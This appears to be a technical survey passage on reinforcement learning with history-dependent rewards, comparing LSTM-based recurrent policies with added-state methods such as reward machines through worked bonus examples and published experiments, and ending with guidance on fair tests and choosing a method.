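Suppose that in the bonus example, ten uneventful weeks pass between the quarter 1 accounts and the quarter 2 decision. The input contains the profit divided by 4, and a flag that is 1 only in the week when the accounts arrive. With a bias of 5 and a weight of −10 on the flag, the forget gate is σ(−5) ≈ 0.007 in that week and σ(5) ≈ 0.993 in every other week. The input gate has the opposite signs. A single cell then behaves like this:

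| Week | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell after a profit of 0 | Cell after a profit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts arrive | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Ten weeks later | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.71 |

If the output gate is also 0.993, the output y is 0 or about 0.605. If the final layer computes the steady plan's value as 12 − 16.5y, it gets the correct values, 12 and 2. When new accounts arrive, the forget gate erases the old profit and the input gate writes the new one, which is the same update rule a designer would write by hand.

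*On Extended Long Short-term Memory and Dependent Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) shows that an LSTM's cell state is a weighted sum of past candidate values, where each weight includes the product of all later forget gates. If the forget gate is 0.993 each week, about 94 per cent of the stored profit remains after 10 weeks and about half after 100. If it is 0.9, only 35 per cent remains after 10 weeks. Some designers therefore start training with a large forget-gate bias, so that the network keeps information by default.

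If the forget and input gates both stay near 1, the cell holds a running total. *xLSTM* (2024) notes that the cell state would be unbounded without the function that squashes it before output. But squashing makes large totals hard to distinguish, since tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 and tanh(4) ≈ 0.999, so rewards need scaling here too.

### From a maze to a standard method

Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning Memory* (2001) combined an LSTM with reinforcement learning and tested it in a T-shaped maze. A sign at the start shows whether the goal is north or south of a distant junction. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. The sign affects only the reward, so the reward is close to purely history-dependent.

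Bakker ran each method ten times at each corridor length from 5 to 70. The LSTM agent succeeded in every run up to length 50, then gradually did worse as the corridor got longer. A simple recurrent network succeeded only in much shorter corridors, and a table-based agent that could switch one memory bit on and off did worst. The LSTM agent needed a second network to guide its exploration. This network learned where value estimates were unreliable and made the agent explore more at the junction than in the corridor. In a harder task, balancing a pole when the controls were sometimes reversed, only two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance it indefinitely.

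*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) adds an LSTM to a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The LSTM helped in Pong when the screen flickered, but it brought no systematic improvement across ten flickering games. It also made little difference in most games without flicker.

For years, researchers used recurrent agents mainly as a weak baseline for specialised methods. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that the agents' weak performance was largely due to poor implementation. Their well-tuned version matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. In two of these, where rewards depended on the whole episode, the recurrent agent needed about a hundredth as much experience as the specialised method.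 The comparison isn't entirely even, because they tuned their own agent extensively.

### Feeding in past rewards and actions

A recurrent network can't recover information it never receives. In the luck version of the bonus example, the observations are "quarter 1" and then "quarter 2", whatever the coin shows. If the network receives only these, its internal vector is the same after a profit of 0 as after a profit of 4, so the network can't beat the memoryless score of 7, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

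The usual remedy is to include the previous action and reward in each input. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, feeds an LSTM the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. In the luck version, the agent can work out the profit from the reward, so it can average 8. In the choice version, the previous action alone would also be enough. As with a one-step window, this works without recurrence if the quarter 2 decision comes straight after the quarter 1 reward, but recurrence is needed when idle weeks separate them.

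Ni and colleagues found that adding past rewards to the agent's input raised the score of a simulated walking robot from 982 to 1,345. The robot couldn't observe its velocity, and the rewards helped reveal it. However, their best agent for rewards that depend on the whole episode received only observations. This worked because the relevant events, such as picking up a key, were visible on the screen, so the same agent would fail in the luck version.

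*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to connect the previous action to the recurrent cell. It points out that papers often leave out such details even when performance depends on them.

If the reward signal disappears after training, the network loses an input it relies on, just as an agent with a running total does.

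### Why full returns stay valid

A policy-gradient method makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works even when observations and rewards depend on the entire history. For an episode of H steps, the gradient of the expected return J is

∇J = E[ Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H) ∇ log π(mₜ, aₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ]

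Here o is the observation, a is the action and m is the agent's memory. The policy π samples both the action and the new memory, so the same formula can be used to train both.

The proof starts from the probability of an episode, which is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the environment. Only the policy's factors depend on the weights that training adjusts. The total reward of a given episode doesn't depend on those weights, so the derivation never uses the Markov property. Finally, rewards earned before step t drop out of the gradient term for that step, because they are already fixed when the agent acts and the average of ∇ log π is zero.

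An LSTM updates its memory deterministically, so the policy only has to assign probabilities to actions. The chain rule then gives the gradient through the memory updates.

Full returns are noisy, and the theorem guarantees only that learning approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. The guarantee also weakens quickly as episodes get longer. If everything else in Kar and colleagues' bound stays fixed, doubling the episode length requires about 2⁷ = 128 times as many episodes to keep the leading term the same.

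### Giving the critic memory too

To reduce the noise in the updates, many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate values. The policy network is then called the actor. A critic without memory is harmless if the algorithm only subtracts its estimate from the full return, because the estimate then changes how noisy the updates are but not their average.

A critic without the actor's memory can cause errors when the algorithm replaces part of the return with the critic's estimate. Suppose the actor in the choice version remembers the quarter 1 profit and responds correctly in quarter 2, but the critic receives only "quarter 2" as input. As in one-step Q-learning without memory, pushing then looks better by 4, so the actor still learns to push and earns 8 instead of 12. A critic that also receives the profit avoids this.

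PPO usually blends critic estimates with actual rewards, using a parameter λ as in TD(λ). If n steps separate the two decisions, the actual quarter 2 reward, which averages 12 after easing and 4 after pushing, has a weight of λⁿ, and the advantage of easing over pushing is

λⁿ(12 − 4) − 4 = 8λⁿ − 4

With the common setting of λ = 0.95, this is positive for gaps of up to 13 steps and negative for longer gaps. A test with a short gap could therefore succeed and miss a fault that appears in the real task.

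Kar and colleagues note that an exact critic would need the whole history as input, and that nobody knows an efficient way to estimate such a critic in general. In practice, designers use a recurrent critic and accept some error. In a simulator, they can give the critic the true memory variable alongside the history, because the agent doesn't need the critic after training.

The actor and critic should have separate recurrent networks. Ni and colleagues tested agents with a shared network on two simple tasks, and the agents learned neither. The critic's gradients were on a different scale from the actor's and may have dominated the updates to the shared network.

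### How far back the gradient reaches

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by treating each time step as one layer of a deep network and working backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it. This requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory, so researchers usually cut long episodes into segments.

A recurrent policy can keep its memory from one segment of an episode to the next even if training cuts the gradient between them. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for one set of robot tasks. There, the internal vector passes between segments and resets only between episodes, while the gradient stops at the edge of each segment.

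But the network can't directly learn a connection longer than the segment. With five-step segments and ten idle weeks, backpropagation never carries an error in the quarter 2 decision back to the week when the accounts arrived, so that error can't train the input gate to open in that week. The network might still store the profit by chance, or because it learned to do so when the gap was shorter.

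Gradients can also fade within a segment. Along an LSTM's cell state, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate. If the gate's value is 0.993, about 93 per cent of the gradient remains after ten steps. If a simple recurrent network halved the gradient at each step, only about 0.1 per cent would remain.

The best segment length depends on the task. Ni and colleagues compared lengths of 5, 64 and more than 100 steps. Shortening the segment from 64 to 5 steps more than doubled the score on one walking task, while lengthening it from 64 to 400 improved the score on another task by 14 per cent. They suggest starting with a medium length, but they used whole episodes when the reward depended on the whole episode. If a designer knows roughly how many past steps the reward depends on, the segment should cover at least that many.

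An agent that updates after every step and stores no experience has the shortest possible segment. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* that the gradient then reaches back only one step. Carrying the derivatives forward along with the memory avoids this, but takes an extremely large amount of computation in an ordinary recurrent network, where every unit affects every other. They use a network in which each unit's memory depends only on its own past, so computing the exact gradient takes an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights. In five memory tasks, their agents were competitive with PPO trained on batches of data, and in simulated robot control they recovered a substantial part of its performance.

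### Old internal vectors in replay

Q-learning and other off-policy methods learn from a replay buffer, which creates a problem specific to recurrent agents. To learn from a segment in the middle of an old episode, the network needs an internal vector to start from. There are four common choices:

- **Start from zero.** This is simple, but the network has no access to anything before the segment.
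- **Store the vector.** The buffer keeps the vector that the agent had at the time, which may have gone stale.
- **Refresh the vector.** The current network first processes some steps before the segment without learning from them, which researchers call burn-in.
- **Replay the whole episode.** The vector is always correct, but long episodes take a lot of computation.

A stored vector goes stale because the network changes how it encodes information during training. Suppose an early version of the network represents a profit of 4 as 0.7 in its first cell, and a later version uses the third cell instead. The later version would read the old vector as a profit of 0. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and developed a training strategy to reduce it. Their agent quadrupled the previous best result on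 a set of 57 Atari games.

For a history-dependent reward, burn-in helps only if it includes the event the reward depends on. If the accounts arrived before the burn-in began, the network can get the profit only from the stored vector.

### Training the memory to predict

Reward alone can be a weak training signal for memory. At the start of training, storing the profit brings no benefit because the policy doesn't use it, and learning to use it brings no benefit until the network stores it. Random starting weights usually let learning begin anyway, but it can be slow.

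Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward, and gave its internal vector to a Q-learning agent. They built a simulator from a charity's mailing records, in which the donation depends on the donor's history and the agent chooses among 12 actions, including sending nothing. The average donations per step were:

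| Agent | Average donation |
|---|---|
| DQN with a window of one to three steps | $9.14 |
| LSTM trained only by Q-learning | $9.35 |
| LSTM trained to predict, then frozen | $9.37 |
| LSTM trained to predict throughout | $9.61 |
| Simple recurrent network trained to predict throughout | $9.66 |

The simulator's reward function was a recurrent network, which may have favoured recurrent agents. The advantage also depended on varied data. The charity had apparently sent every donor the same type of mail at each step, and when the reinforcement learning agents were trained on data with those choices, they did worse than models that only predicted the next donation.

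By contrast, Kar and colleagues found that a small discrete memory trained directly for reward outperformed two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' approximate information state, which learns its memory by prediction, in all five test environments. These were two mazes, a medical treatment problem, a machine repair problem and a pole-balancing task with positions hidden, and the comparison used ten random seeds.

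Comparing each run's peak score somewhat favours their own method, because its scores fluctuated more and so peaked higher, but it also led on the average learning curves. They tested no LSTM, so the experiment doesn't show that their method would beat one. Several of the environments also hide part of the state that drives the transitions, so predicting observations may require remembering details that don't matter for the reward.

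In an NMRDP, only the reward prediction needs memory, so learning to predict rewards can train the network to store the quarter 1 profit even before its policy uses it. Reward prediction is therefore the more promising extra task for history-dependent rewards.

### When the reward doesn't lead to the memory

A network can't learn to remember something its agent never encounters. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this with five memory architectures and a memoryless control. They trained the agents with PPO, with and without novelty bonuses, over ten seeds. The three tasks need different kinds of memory:

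- **Hidden path:** the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.
- **Cue:** the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object.
- **Recall:** the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order.

The table shows the success rates. In the first two tasks, the agent receives a reward only for success, and in the third it receives a reward at the end for correct symbols. The bonus is E3B, which rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has already seen in the episode.

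| Network | Path | Path with bonus | Cue | Cue with bonus | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Memoryless | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The next three are newer designs that process long sequences efficiently.

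In the cue task, guessing succeeds half the time. The LSTM agent did no better than that without a bonus, but almost always succeeded with one. The network could store the cue in both cases, but without the bonus the agent had no incentive to go and look at it. In the recall task, every agent sees the symbols whatever it does, so the bonus made no real difference.

The hidden path task also tests how much a network can remember. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded each step of progress along the path, the LSTM agent still reached only 0.26, while RetNet reached 0.75. The LSTM's low score is less of a concern for history-dependent rewards, because the path in this task determines where the agent ends up as well as its reward. The LSTM did well on the cue and recall tasks, where the past mainly affects the reward. The study used the same settings for every architecture, so separate tuning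 might change the ranking.

Frequent rewards don't help if they reward the wrong behavior. Rewarding the agent for revisiting familiar cells reduced success on the hidden path to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the five networks with memory. A penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step reduced success to zero. The agents learned to stay on safe cells and never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that would have taught them to remember the path. Adding either of the two bonuses tested restored learning.

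The agent therefore learns to remember information only if the reward leads it to that information and the network can retain it. In the bonus example, a firm could meet the first condition by making sure both profits and both plans occur often during early training.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

An LSTM can also help assign credit rather than choose actions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains one to predict, after each step, the episode's total reward. The change in that prediction becomes the step's new reward. This resembles the method of rewarding the agent for the change in a score, except that the score is a learned prediction.

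In the choice version with coin-toss actions, a perfect predictor would expect a total of 8 after easing and 7 after pushing. The new rewards are:

| Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Original average rewards | New rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Steady | 0, then 12 | 8, then 4 | 12 |
| Ease | Gamble | 0, then 4 | 8, then −4 | 4 |
| Push | Steady | 4, then 2 | 7, then −1 | 6 |
| Push | Gamble | 4, then 4 | 7, then 1 | 8 |

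Easing now has a higher immediate reward than pushing. The steady plan averages 1.5 and the gamble −1.5, so an agent that only compares average immediate rewards finds the best plan. A final reward corrects any prediction error, such as the difference between a gamble's average and its actual result, so every episode keeps its original total and the optimal policies stay the same.

The new reward can still depend on history. In the table, the steady plan brings 4 after easing and −1 after pushing. RUDDER also doesn't give the actor memory, so a memoryless actor would still average only 7 in the luck version.

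Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than Q-learning and Monte Carlo methods on artificial tasks with long delays. It had higher final scores than PPO in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower scores in the other 23, and its clearest gains were in games with delayed rewards. They warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences, takes extra time to train and may create misleading rewards when its predictions are wrong.

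### Attention and language-model agents

A recurrent network compresses the past into a fixed-size vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can instead keep every earlier step in its input, called the context. Its attention mechanism compares the current step with each earlier one and takes an average weighted toward the steps that match best. The quarter 1 profit can therefore influence the quarter 2 decision directly, without passing through ten forget gates.

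Attention compares each new step with all the earlier ones, so a history of 1,000 steps requires about 500,000 comparisons in each attention layer. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reduce this computation by compressing the history into a fixed-size memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues connect the failures on their recall task to the known difficulty of exact copying with such compressed designs, but they didn't test full attention.

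A language-model agent's context serves as its memory. Kar and colleagues use a chatbot as an example of a process that depends on its history. A reply such as "yes" can't be understood without the question before it, and the user's satisfaction depends on the whole conversation. As long as the conversation fits in the context, the agent has the history it needs. But it can't use a reward that the surrounding program never writes into the context, so in the luck version it would need to see the quarter 1 accounts.

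Long tasks eventually fill the context. If the program deletes the oldest text, the agent keeps only a window of recent steps. If it replaces that text with a summary, the summary works like the internal vector of a recurrent policy. A summary that includes "quarter 1 is complete" but leaves out the profit would put the agent back at 7.

Kar and colleagues' theorem suggests a way to train the summary. Their agent samples its next memory, as a language model samples text, so the same full-return gradient could make useful summaries more likely. However, their experiments used only small discrete memories, and returns from long tasks would be very noisy. If the designer knows which numbers the reward rule uses, having the program copy them unchanged into every new context is simpler.

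## How added state and recurrent policies compare in experiments

If a designer knows which facts about the past the reward uses, adding them to the state should be easier than training a recurrent network to discover them. Several studies have tested this by training both kinds of agent on the same tasks. The agents with added state usually performed better, but they often had other advantages too.

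### Learned machines against LSTMs

In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues published an early comparison between agents that learned a reward machine from experience and agents that used an LSTM. They extended it in 2021 with a better method of searching for reward machines, which improved their results considerably.

All three tasks use the cookie problem's layout of three rooms and a hallway, where the agent sees only the room it is in. Its moves fail 5 per cent of the time. The hallway looks the same on every visit, but the right way to go depends on what the agent saw earlier.

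- **Cookie:** the agent presses a button to make each cookie appear, and has 5,000 steps to eat as many as it can.
- **Symbol:** a sign in one room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to go to the matching symbol, in the room the arrow indicates if there is one. It earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- **Two keys:** two locked doors stand between the agent and the coffee. Each needs its own key, the agent can carry only one at a time, and the keys' locations change from episode to episode.

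The agents had the following:

| | Machine agents | LSTM agents | Window agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Learned machine with up to 10 states | LSTM with 64 to 512 units | Last 10 observations |
| Learning algorithm | Double DQN | A3C, ACER or PPO | Double DQN |
| Output of the event detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs per task | 30 | At least 30 per algorithm | 5 |
| Score reported | Median run | Best run | Best run |

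Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values. A3C and ACER, like PPO, train an actor and a critic.

The machine agents reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close to one in the symbol task. The other agents all did better than random but made little progress on any task. In the two-keys task, machine agents that also replayed each step in other machine states found much better policies than those that used the machine only as memory.

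The researchers compared the best of the LSTM agents' 30 runs with the winning method's median, which favoured the LSTM agents. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 30 runs would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, while the median would be close to the average. Bad luck therefore can't explain the LSTM agents' results. Missing information can't either, at least in the cookie task, because every agent received a detector signal when it pressed the button or ate a cookie.

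Poor settings are a more serious possibility, especially since Ni and colleagues later succeeded with carefully tuned recurrent agents. Each LSTM run used a randomly chosen network size and learning rate, and PPO and ACER runs also varied one other setting. If one in ten combinations had worked, 30 random draws would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But all other settings stayed at their defaults, and an unsuitable default, such as a training segment that was too short, would have harmed all 30 runs.

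The window agent failed even though it used the same algorithm as the machine agents. The best route between any two rooms takes fewer than 10 steps, so an efficient agent would still have the last room it visited in its window. But an untrained agent may wander in the hallway for much longer and lose that information before learning to use it. A machine state keeps the information however long the agent wanders.

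The machines also depend on suitable event detectors. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a task in which an unseen force pulls the agent away from a cookie until it presses a button. The detectors register only the button and the cookie. Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, but not which events are possible. Their search method uses only which events are possible, so it may not find the machine that tracks whether the force is on. An LSTM could in principle learn to detect the force from the agent's movements.

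### Fair shares of doughnuts and loans

The reward rule was known in the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2024. In the first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the agent chooses who gets the doughnut. Choosing an absent customer wastes it. If customer i has received uᵢ doughnuts so far, the reward for a step is

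r = log(u₁ + 1) + log(u₂ + 1) + … + log(u₅ + 1)

or 0 if the agent wastes the doughnut. The logarithm makes an extra doughnut worth more to a customer who has had few.

The researchers compared five DQN agents:

| Agent | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full | Each customer's count |
| Min | Each count minus the smallest count |
| Reset | The counts, which return to zero whenever they are all equal |
| GRU | A learned vector with 256 entries |
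| FairQCM | The same counts as Full, plus up to 32 counterfactual experiences per step |

FairQCM did best. The GRU agent beat some of the agents with hand-designed memory. It also learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts, which Alamdari and colleagues attribute to its focus on the recent past.

The second experiment simulates a bank that lends to four people in two groups. One group starts with a repayment probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. Each repayment raises the borrower's probability by 0.1 and each default lowers it by 0.1, within limits. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the two groups' numbers of loans, with a large penalty if the bank misses a 10 per cent profit margin by step 40. Every agent learned to reach the profit margin. FairQCM again did best, this time with the Min memory, and the GRU agent again beat some of the others.

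A learned memory can beat an exact count because exact counts can be hard to learn from. After 50 doughnuts, the five counts can take 316,251 combinations, but to serve the customers in turn, the agent only needs to know who is behind. If it keeps everyone within one doughnut of each other, the Min memory has 31 possible values. An agent with full counts has to learn that 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 calls for the same choice as 13, 13, 13, 13, 12, and it sees the larger numbers only late in an episode. Counterfactual experiences help because the agent also learns from each real step about nearby counts, in which every customer has had one or two more doughnuts.

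A compact memory can also leave out too much. When every customer has had one doughnut, the reward is about 3.5, and when every customer has had ten, it is about 12. The Min memory is all zeros in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the reward, although it still shows whose turn it is. In the lending task, by contrast, the reward depends only on the gap between the groups, so storing just the gap loses no information about the reward and reduces the number of possible memory values from 861 to 81.

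These results are weaker evidence about memory than they first appear, because much of the immediate reward depends on who is at the counter, which an agent can see without any memory. Suppose four customers have had ten doughnuts each and a fifth has had twelve. Giving the next doughnut to the fifth customer instead of one of the others lowers that step's reward by only about 0.01, while wasting the doughnut lowers it by about 12.

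The agents' settings differed too. In the doughnut task, FairQCM learned from 2,048 experiences per update, the GRU agent from 256 and the other agents from 64. The GRU agent's learning rate was 20 times higher than the others'. Its replay buffer held ten episodes, compared with four for the agents with handmade memory and no counterfactuals. These differences could explain some of the GRU agent's advantage over those agents.

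### An LSTM that supplies the state

Added state and recurrent networks can also be combined. In 2022, Early and colleagues trained an LSTM to learn the reward and the memory it depends on, then gave both to an ordinary agent. Their study covers cases where people can't score each step but can score a whole episode, as a judge scores a gymnastics routine.

In their best design, a network first turns the current state and action into a list of features. The LSTM reads these features and updates a vector with two entries. A final network receives both the vector and the current features, and predicts the reward for the step. Training adjusts all three parts to minimise

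(G − Σ r̂ₜ)²

where G is the episode's score and r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t. The model has to divide each score among the steps, and it can do this accurately only if its vector stores what the reward depends on.

An agent then trains on the predicted rewards, with the LSTM's vector added to its state. The agent's policy is not recurrent, because the vector serves as the memory variable h.

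Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks. In the first four, the agent moves around a square and sees only its own position.

| Task | Reward | True memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure zone costs 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards | Number of steps so far |
| Moving | The treasure zone pays 1 per step but keeps moving from side to side | The zone's position and direction |
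| Key | The treasure zone pays only after the agent has visited a key zone | Whether it has the key |
| Charger | The treasure zone pays more the longer the agent has charged | Charge level from 0 to 1 |
| Lunar Lander | The agent must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover | Steps on the pad, up to 50 |

Agents that received the true reward but no memory did badly. Agents with the best LSTM model came close to those with the true reward and memory, and did better on Timer and Lunar Lander. A reward model without memory also failed. In the Key task, its average squared error in predicting an episode's score was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best LSTM model.

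Early and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the learned vector more easily than the true memory, and that some errors in the predicted reward may have helped guide it. Scale could be a simpler explanation. The true memory is a number up to 100 in Timer and up to 50 in Lunar Lander, and the researchers added it directly to a state whose positions are mostly below 1. In the other three tasks, the true memory is already between −1 and 1, as an LSTM's output always is. Dividing the step count by 100 would easily test this.

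The Lunar Lander result also needs some caution because the evaluation focused on the better half of the ten models for each design, as many had got stuck early in training. Network design mattered a great deal too, since only agents whose reward model passed the current features directly to the final network learned to hover reliably.

The method needs plenty of varied data. The first four tasks each used 5,000 random episodes, selected to cover many different outcomes. Random actions would rarely land a spacecraft, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander episodes came from agents trained on the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the reward would need another source of good episodes.

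The scores came from the true reward function, not from people, who usually find it easier to compare two episodes than to score them exactly. To imitate human error, the researchers swapped scores between episodes. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of them before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct scores. They didn't test an LSTM policy trained directly on the true reward, so the study shows that the combination works but not that it beats a recurrent policy.

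### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A newer method needs neither event detectors nor a reward rule. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a reward machine by gradient descent, like any other neural network. One part of the network looks at the current observation and gives a probability pⱼ to each possible event j. The machine's state is a list of probabilities q, which it updates by

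qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ)

where the matrix Tⱼ contains the probabilities of moving between machine states after event j. Suppose the machine is certain to be in "no coffee", and the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent has just picked up coffee. If the matrices are correct, the new state is 0.9 "has coffee" and 0.1 "no coffee". Training adjusts the event probabilities and the matrices to predict the observed rewards, and the agent's policy receives q along with the observation.

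Dewidar and Umili compared their method with recurrent agents on tasks that involved visiting items in a grid, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Both approaches used the same learning algorithm and settings, with five runs per task. Their method generally earned more reward, most clearly when the agent had to avoid certain items, probably because every violation brought an immediate penalty that the machine could learn from. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the researchers supplied the number of event types, which a designer may not know.

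This machine is a kind of recurrent network, since it carries a vector from one step to the next. It differs from the recurrent agents in that its vector has the form of an automaton's state and it learns by predicting rewards. The experiment can't show which of these differences helped. One could find out by training an LSTM to predict rewards and giving its vector to the same policy, much as Early and colleagues did.

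Learned reward machines also did better than recurrent networks in Parac and colleagues' 2026 tests with noisy sensors. Other recent studies of reward machines did not include recurrent agents. Krug and Neider compared their agents with Q-learning and with a DQN that took the last 100 states as input. That window should have been long enough for their tasks, but the DQN still did badly, as the window agent did in the three-room experiments.

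In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, every agent could see the machine's state. On tasks with continuous positions, a version of QR-Max reached near-optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a DQN with the same inputs needed more than 500. An agent with the right memory can therefore still learn slowly, so when two agents differ in both memory and learning algorithm, a gap this large is weak evidence about the effect of memory.

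### Objections to the comparisons

In the three-room study, the machine agents learned from a replay buffer, while A3C and PPO normally discard experience after using it. Replay alone doesn't explain the machine agents' success, since the window agent also used it and still failed. But the difference in replay makes it hard to interpret the size of the gap between the machine agents and A3C and PPO.

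The machine agents in that study and in Dewidar and Umili's also trained their memory to predict events or rewards, whereas the recurrent agents had to learn what to remember from the policy's own training signal. Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Kar and colleagues gave conflicting evidence on whether prediction helps.

FairQCM has the advantage of knowing the reward rule in advance, which it needs to calculate its counterfactual rewards. This makes the comparison unfair if it is meant to test which memory learns better, but not if the designer actually knows the rule.

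The small tasks probably favour explicit memory because most of them need only a few machine states or one or two numbers, which an automaton or a counter can store exactly. Recurrent networks should have more of an advantage when the relevant history is large or hard to describe, such as a long conversation, but none of these comparisons included such a case.

Some tasks combine history-dependent rewards with hidden state in the environment. In the cookie and two-keys tasks, the agent has to work out where things are. The symbol task fits this subject better, because the sign seen earlier mainly determines which choice earns the reward. The machine agents did well there too. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments and Early and colleagues' first four tasks, only the reward depends on the past.

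### What a fair test would hold fixed

A test of memory alone should give every agent the same inputs, including past rewards and the output of any event detectors. The learning algorithm, use of replay and number of environment steps should also be the same. The step count should include any random exploration used to build a machine, such as the 200,000 steps Toro Icarte and colleagues used to build their first.

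Malegaonkar and colleagues' comparison of recurrent networks comes close to this standard. It used identical settings throughout and reported 95 per cent intervals, but it didn't include an agent with explicit memory. Its results show why all agents need to use the same exploration method. In the cue task, Mamba-2 beat the LSTM when neither used a novelty bonus, but lost to it when both did.

Identical settings can suit one network better than another, so it is fairer to give each method an equal tuning budget. For example, the tester can try 30 random combinations of settings for each method, then rerun each method's best combination with new seeds. Without the rerun, the reported score would include the luck that made that combination look best.

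The test should also separate the source of the memory from the way it learns. Five agents would be enough:

- one with no memory
- one with the true memory variable
- one with an LSTM trained only through the policy
- one with an LSTM trained to predict rewards
- one with a learned machine trained to predict rewards

The luck version of the bonus example would make a good first task, with idle weeks added between the quarter 1 accounts and the quarter 2 decision. The best possible average in quarter 2 is 7 without memory and 8 with it, so the tester can report how much of that 1-point difference each agent recovers. Increasing the gap from 10 weeks to 100 would show how long it can get before each method starts to fail. The choice version should come second, because it also tests whether the agent can assign credit across the gap.

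Even in this small task, 20 test episodes per policy are too few for a reliable comparison. The quarter 2 reward has a standard deviation of about 6.3 under the best policy with memory and 5 under the best one without. With 20 episodes each, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of 1.8, which is larger than the one-point gap being measured. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 260 episodes each. It is quicker to show the agent each possible quarter 1 profit once, record which plan it chooses, and calculate the average reward exactly. If the policy chooses randomly, the tester can use its probabilities of choosing each plan.

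### Choosing a method

If someone has to check what the agent remembers, that need can determine whether to use added state or a recurrent policy. A designer can read a learned machine directly. In a continuous version of the office, Krug and Neider's program learned a machine whose first reward zone had edges within about 0.002 of the true ones, and they could see exactly where it was wrong. Early and colleagues could plot their LSTM's vector because it had only two entries, and in the Key task the plot clearly separated steps with and without the key. A vector with hundreds of entries is much harder to interpret.

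A designer can start at the top of the table below and try the first method whose conditions fit. The last method makes the fewest assumptions about the reward but usually needs the most data and tuning.

| Reward rule | Memory needed | Length of dependence | Data needed | Easy to inspect? | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | A few numbers | Any | Least | Yes | Running totals or differences in the state |
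| Known | A few stages | Any | Least | Yes | Handwritten reward machine with counterfactual experiences |
| Known | Many counts | Any | Moderate | Yes | Compact counts with counterfactual experiences |
| Unknown | Recent events only | A few steps | Moderate | Partly | Window of observations, actions and rewards |
| Unknown, but event detectors exist | A few stages | Any | Varied episodes | Yes | Learned reward machine |
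| Unknown, without event detectors | A few stages | Any | Many varied episodes | Partly | Symbolic or neural reward machine |
| Unknown, with scores only for whole episodes | A few numbers | Up to hundreds of steps | Thousands of scored episodes | Partly | LSTM reward model that adds its vector to the state |
| Unknown | Large or hard to describe | Preferably within one training segment | Most, usually from a simulator | No | Recurrent policy with past actions and rewards as inputs |
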